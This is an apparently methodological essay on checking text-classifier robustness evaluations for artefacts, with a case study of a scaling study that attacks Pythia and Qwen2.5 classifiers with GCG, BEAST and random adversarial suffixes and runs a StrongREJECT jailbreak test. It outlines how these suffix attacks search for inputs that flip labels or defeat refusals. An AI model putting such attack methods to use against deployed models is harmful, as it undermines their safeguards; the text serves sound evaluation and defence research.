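A histogram of the predictions identifies the constant filter and the filter that gives a fixed answer to altered text, but it can't distinguish the other three from one another. Even a completely successful attack leaves the histogram unchanged, because the filter then labels all the spam "ham" and all the ham "spam".

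The evaluator should report the attack's success rate for each class with the counts, for example "36 of 40 spam, 9 of 930 ham", so that readers can calculate confidence intervals and class weights. A rate near 0% for one class and near 100% for the other suggests that the filter gives the same answer to all altered text. If both rates are low, the filter may be robust, or the attack may have been too weak or had no signal to guide it.

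If the evaluator saved the classifier's scores, they can help distinguish these cases. On reviews altered by PWWS, average confidence fell by 11 points for Raina and colleagues' ordinary DeBERTa model, but by less than 0.1 points for the overconfident and underconfident copies. Scores that barely change under attack are a warning sign, whether they are high or low. A log of the attack's queries gives a more direct test. If most edits leave the score unchanged to the last stored digit, the attack had almost no information to guide it.

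### Checks with a few hundred new inputs

The evaluator can test whether the classifier responds to the altered part of a text or to the rest by adding the same suffixes to messages of every class. Suppose an attack has produced some suffixes that make spam look like ham and others that make ham look like spam. Adding each kind to both spam and ham gives four combinations. The last three columns show how three filters that work in different ways classify them.

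| Message | Suffix made for | Uses the message | Flags any suffix | Infers the label from the suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Spam | Spam | Spam | Spam |
| Ham | Ham | Ham | Spam | Ham |
| Spam | Ham | Spam | Spam | Ham |
| Ham | Spam | Ham | Spam | Spam |

An ordinary attack on both classes tests only matching combinations of message and suffix. On those, a filter that has learned which suffixes usually accompany spam gives the same answers as one that uses the message. Swapping the suffixes between the classes distinguishes the two filters without requiring a new search.

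Another quick test is to replace the whole text with a real example of another class that the classifier labels correctly. The predicted label must change. If it doesn't, the evaluation code is probably sending the old text or reusing a stored prediction, since a constant classifier would have no correctly labelled examples of another class to substitute. If the replacements are chosen at random, without checking how the classifier labels them, the working filter would switch to "spam" for 80% of spam replacements and to "ham" for 98% of ham replacements, while a constant filter would never switch.

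The evaluator should then repeat the test with the suffix left in place. If replacing the message changes the label only when there is no suffix, the suffix determines the label.

Howe and colleagues use two artificial tasks that suit this test because changing one word changes the correct label with certainty. In PasswordMatch, the model grants access if the user's password matches the system's. One of their attacked examples has the system password "spinodal", the user password "distraught" and a string of unrelated tokens at the end. Changing "distraught" to "spinodal" and keeping the string should change the answer from "denied" to "granted".

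### Checks that need another attack

Raising the attack budget shows whether the attack is making progress. Howe and colleagues analyse their results with a model in which the logarithm of the odds of success rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation κ, so that

S/(1 − S) = 10^b · κ^a,

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. When S is small, it is roughly proportional to κ^a. If a is 1, for example, an attack that succeeds 2% of the time will succeed 17% of the time with ten times the computation and 67% of the time with a hundred times.

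An attack success rate that stays at zero as the edit budget grows suggests a constant classifier, edits that never reach the model, or an attack with no signal to guide it. A rate that jumps to the share of one class as soon as the attack changes anything, and then stays there, suggests that the classifier gives a fixed answer to altered text. If the rate falls as the budget grows, the search or the code is faulty, because an attack that keeps its best result can't do worse with a larger budget. The evaluator can also let the attack replace every word. The attack could then turn the text into a real example of another class, so if it still fails against a classifier that passed the replacement test, the search is at fault.

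If the scores hardly vary, the next step is to recalibrate them and attack again. A large fall in robust accuracy means the original scores had kept the attack from finding adversarial examples. If robust accuracy stays high, other forms of masking are still possible, particularly when the score can take only a few values.

Comparing attacks that work in different ways can reveal masking without recalibration. BAE was the weakest of the four attacks on Raina and colleagues' ordinary model but the strongest on the overconfident copy. A defence that reverses the ranking of the attacks may be interfering with the attacks' search.

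The size of the gap between a model's accuracy under two attacks can also be a clue. Wu and colleagues tested 16 variants on long-tailed images, and 11 were less than three points more accurate under PGD than under AutoAttack. The larger gaps for reweighting the loss and rescaling the classifier therefore stand out.

If texts that fooled the undefended model fool the defended model more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack is missing adversarial examples, as happened in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments. The opposite result is less informative, because texts that fool one model may not fool another.

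An adaptive attack has to target the weaknesses that earlier checks suggested. If the defence seems to flag odd endings, the attacker could end the text with an ordinary sentence or put the odd words in the middle. If the signal doesn't seem to show up in the scores, the attacker could use differences between logits.

Repeating the whole evaluation with different random seeds comes last because it usually means retraining the model. Suppose three training runs have attack success rates of 0%, 35% and 38%. The mean of 24% is not representative of any of them, and the run with 0% has probably collapsed. Its class-wise accuracy would confirm this. An unusual spread can also be a clue. Raina and colleagues report that accuracy under TextFooler had a spread of ±0.5 points with ordinary training but ±5.0 points with normalized gradients.

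### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| S is zero at every budget | Constant answer, edits that don't reach the model, or no signal | Replace the text with a real example of another class |
| R is close to the share of the largest class | The model may give nearly every input that class | Class-wise rates with counts |
| S differs between test sets, but the class-wise rates don't | Different class mixes | Report the class-wise rates and the label counts |
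| S is near 0% for one class and near 100% for another | Fixed answer to altered text | Swap suffixes between classes |
| S falls after a defence, but R falls too | Lower clean accuracy | Compare the models on texts that both get right |
| Scores hardly move under attack | Hidden signal | Recalibrate and attack again |
| Transferred texts work better than a direct attack | Hidden signal or a poor search | Adaptive attack |
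| Random edits work as well as the attack | Guessing, or a fixed answer that suits the attacker | Clean accuracy per class, then swapped suffixes |
| S is high, but people give the altered texts new labels | Edits that changed the correct answer | Count only the valid examples |
| One seed has a rate of zero and the others don't | Collapse in one training run | Class-wise accuracy for that seed |
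| S is low in every class and rises smoothly with the budget | Possibly real robustness at the tested budget | Stronger adaptive attacks |

Several causes can occur together. For instance, a filter that gives the same answer to all altered text can also be overconfident, and recalibrating it would not change that answer.

### A scaling study as a test case

Howe and colleagues' study is a good test case because it documents far more than most. The researchers, most of them at FAR AI, studied how robustness changes as models get larger and as attackers and defenders use more computation. They used ten sizes of Pythia, an openly documented family of language models, and several sizes of the more capable Qwen2.5, up to 14 billion parameters. They turned each model into a classifier by replacing its output layer and training it for three passes over 20,000 examples.

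The table lists the six classification tasks, the lowest clean accuracy reported for the smallest and largest models, and the strength of the main attack on models without adversarial training.

| Task | Pythia, 7.6M and 11.6B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B and 14B | Attack iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam: is the email spam? | 98.0%, 99.0% | 99.5%, 99.5% | 10 |
| IMDB: is the film review positive? | 86.1%, 95.5% | 95.0%, 96.5% | 10 |
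| PasswordMatch: are the passwords the same? | 99.5%, 99.5% | not tested | 10 |
| WordLength: which word is longer? | 87.6%, 96.0% | not tested | 2 |
| Helpful: in which conversation is the assistant more helpful? | 60.9%, 60.9% | 67.0%, 71.0% | 2 |
| Harmless: in which is it more harmless? | 59.4%, 68.8% | 66.8%, 71.0% | 2 |

A seventh task, StrongREJECT, tests whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests. GPT-4o judges the responses, and the attack success rate covers only requests the model refused before the attack.

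The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts with ten arbitrary tokens at the end of the text. Each iteration uses the gradient to find promising replacements, tries 128 of them and keeps the best. BEAST builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time, keeping the seven best versions at each step. RandomToken draws ten random tokens, and draws again if they fail.

RandomToken is the random baseline that such a study needs. It gets a generous 1,280 tries on every task, the same number of candidates that GCG tests in ten iterations and slightly more than BEAST tests in 25. GCG also computes gradients, so its budget is not exactly equal to RandomToken's even at ten iterations. On tasks where GCG gets only two iterations, RandomToken gets five times as many tries.

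Howe and colleagues found that size alone doesn't reliably make a model robust. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on Spam, the model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. But at any given model size, when the defender doubled the computation spent on this training, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate on Spam by less than doubling theirs. The attacker's advantage was smaller for larger models, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

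### What the study's records rule out

The design of Howe and colleagues' experiments makes several of the artefacts unlikely. They calculate the attack success rate only on examples that the model classified correctly before the attack, and they plot clean accuracy throughout adversarial training. They chose different attack strengths for different tasks to keep the success rates away from 0% and 100%, where models would look alike. They also excluded texts of more than 1,000 tokens, about half of what Pythia can process, so the length limit should not have cut off the suffixes.

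For most of the classification results, the plots show the median of at least three seeds and shade the range from lowest to highest, which would reveal a single collapsed run. The computationally intensive attack at the beginning of the text was run with only one seed.

The paper doesn't give label shares or per-class rates, but the label counts for one task are public. FAR AI's *EnronSpam*, the dataset behind the Spam task, has about 15,300 ham (negative) and 15,900 spam (positive) emails. Always answering "spam" would therefore score about 51%, far below the models' clean accuracy of 98% or more. The IMDB reviews are also split almost exactly in half.

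Howe and colleagues evaluated their adversarially trained models on 500 clean and 500 attacked examples. If they drew the 500 emails at random, ham probably made up at least 45% of them, so the rates of under 5% after adversarial training rule out a model that labels every email that has a suffix as spam. By the same figures, if the overall rate is 5%, the rate for either ham or spam alone can't exceed about 11%.

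The low rates on Spam show that no suffix rule resulted there, though the training procedure might otherwise have been a reason to suspect one. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples and added them to a pool, from which they drew up to 800 of the round's 1,000 training texts. After the first few rounds, the draw favoured recent examples and those with a high loss. If the pool held 1,000 attacked texts from each class and the attack always worked better on spam, their formula would initially make a spam text about 12 times as likely to be drawn as an equally recent ham text. Anyone reusing the procedure could easily record the class mix of each draw.

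The attack success rate rose smoothly with computation, both before and after adversarial training, which wouldn't happen if the scores gave the search no signal to follow. On Spam, an attack that used a millionth of Pythia's pretraining computation succeeded 50% of the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after a small amount of it. Recalibrating the scores and attacking again would show whether flatter scores explain any of that drop.

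Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, and the larger ones stayed mostly robust when the attack inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text. Howe and colleagues checked whether a simple filter for improbable text could stop BEAST. The attack raised the average improbability in nine of 21 examples and the maximum in two. Ordinary texts varied so much in improbability that any threshold would have caused many errors.

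The sample size matters most for the 2% threshold. With about 495 correctly classified emails, a 2% rate is roughly ten successful attacks, with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 3.7%. The overall trend is more certain than any single point because it is based on many models and stages of training.

### Where class-wise rates would add something

Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models against random suffixes and then attacked them with GCG. For small models, the attack success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models improved less. The researchers suspect that small models use simpler heuristics to identify attacks, so merely seeing odd suffixes in training helps them.

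On balanced classes, an attack success rate of 75% could mean that the attack flips 75% of each class, or that it flips 50% of one class and all of the other because the model favours one label whenever the input has an odd suffix. If the model always gave the same label under attack, the overall rate would fall to about 50%. The published rates fit either explanation, so they are not evidence that the models favour one label. Class-wise rates from the same predictions would distinguish the two explanations without another attack.

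Results on Helpful and Harmless are harder to interpret because no model reached 75% clean accuracy on either. If the two labels are equally common and each model's answers are either reliably correct or random, the earlier formula gives the share of correct answers that are right by chance. On Helpful, this share is 64% for both the smallest and the largest Pythia model. On Harmless, it falls from 68% for the smallest to 45% for the largest.

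Correct answers that a model guessed are probably easy to flip. On Harmless, a larger model could therefore have an attack success rate up to 23 points lower just because it guesses less often. On Helpful, guessing less often can't explain a difference between the smallest and largest Pythia models, since their reported accuracy is the same. Accuracy may also be low because both datasets come from comparisons between responses. If people often disagree about which response is better, even an excellent model would miss many of the labels.

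Howe and colleagues used only two iterations of GCG on Helpful, Harmless and WordLength. Clean accuracy on WordLength was at least 87.6%, so the use of such a weak attack doesn't show that the models were guessing on Helpful and Harmless.

A rule that picks the longer conversation would be a particularly useful baseline for Helpful, because the more helpful conversation is the longer one in both examples the paper prints. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but the suffix comes straight after the second conversation, so a model that favours length might be easier to push towards "second" than towards "first". Class-wise rates would show whether this happens.

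An evaluator could also use the existing seeds to remove most lucky guesses, by computing the attack success rate only on examples that three separately trained models all classified correctly. At 60.9% accuracy, if the guesses were independent, lucky guesses would fall from 64% to 31% of the correct answers. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because models that start from the same pretrained network tend to make similar mistakes.
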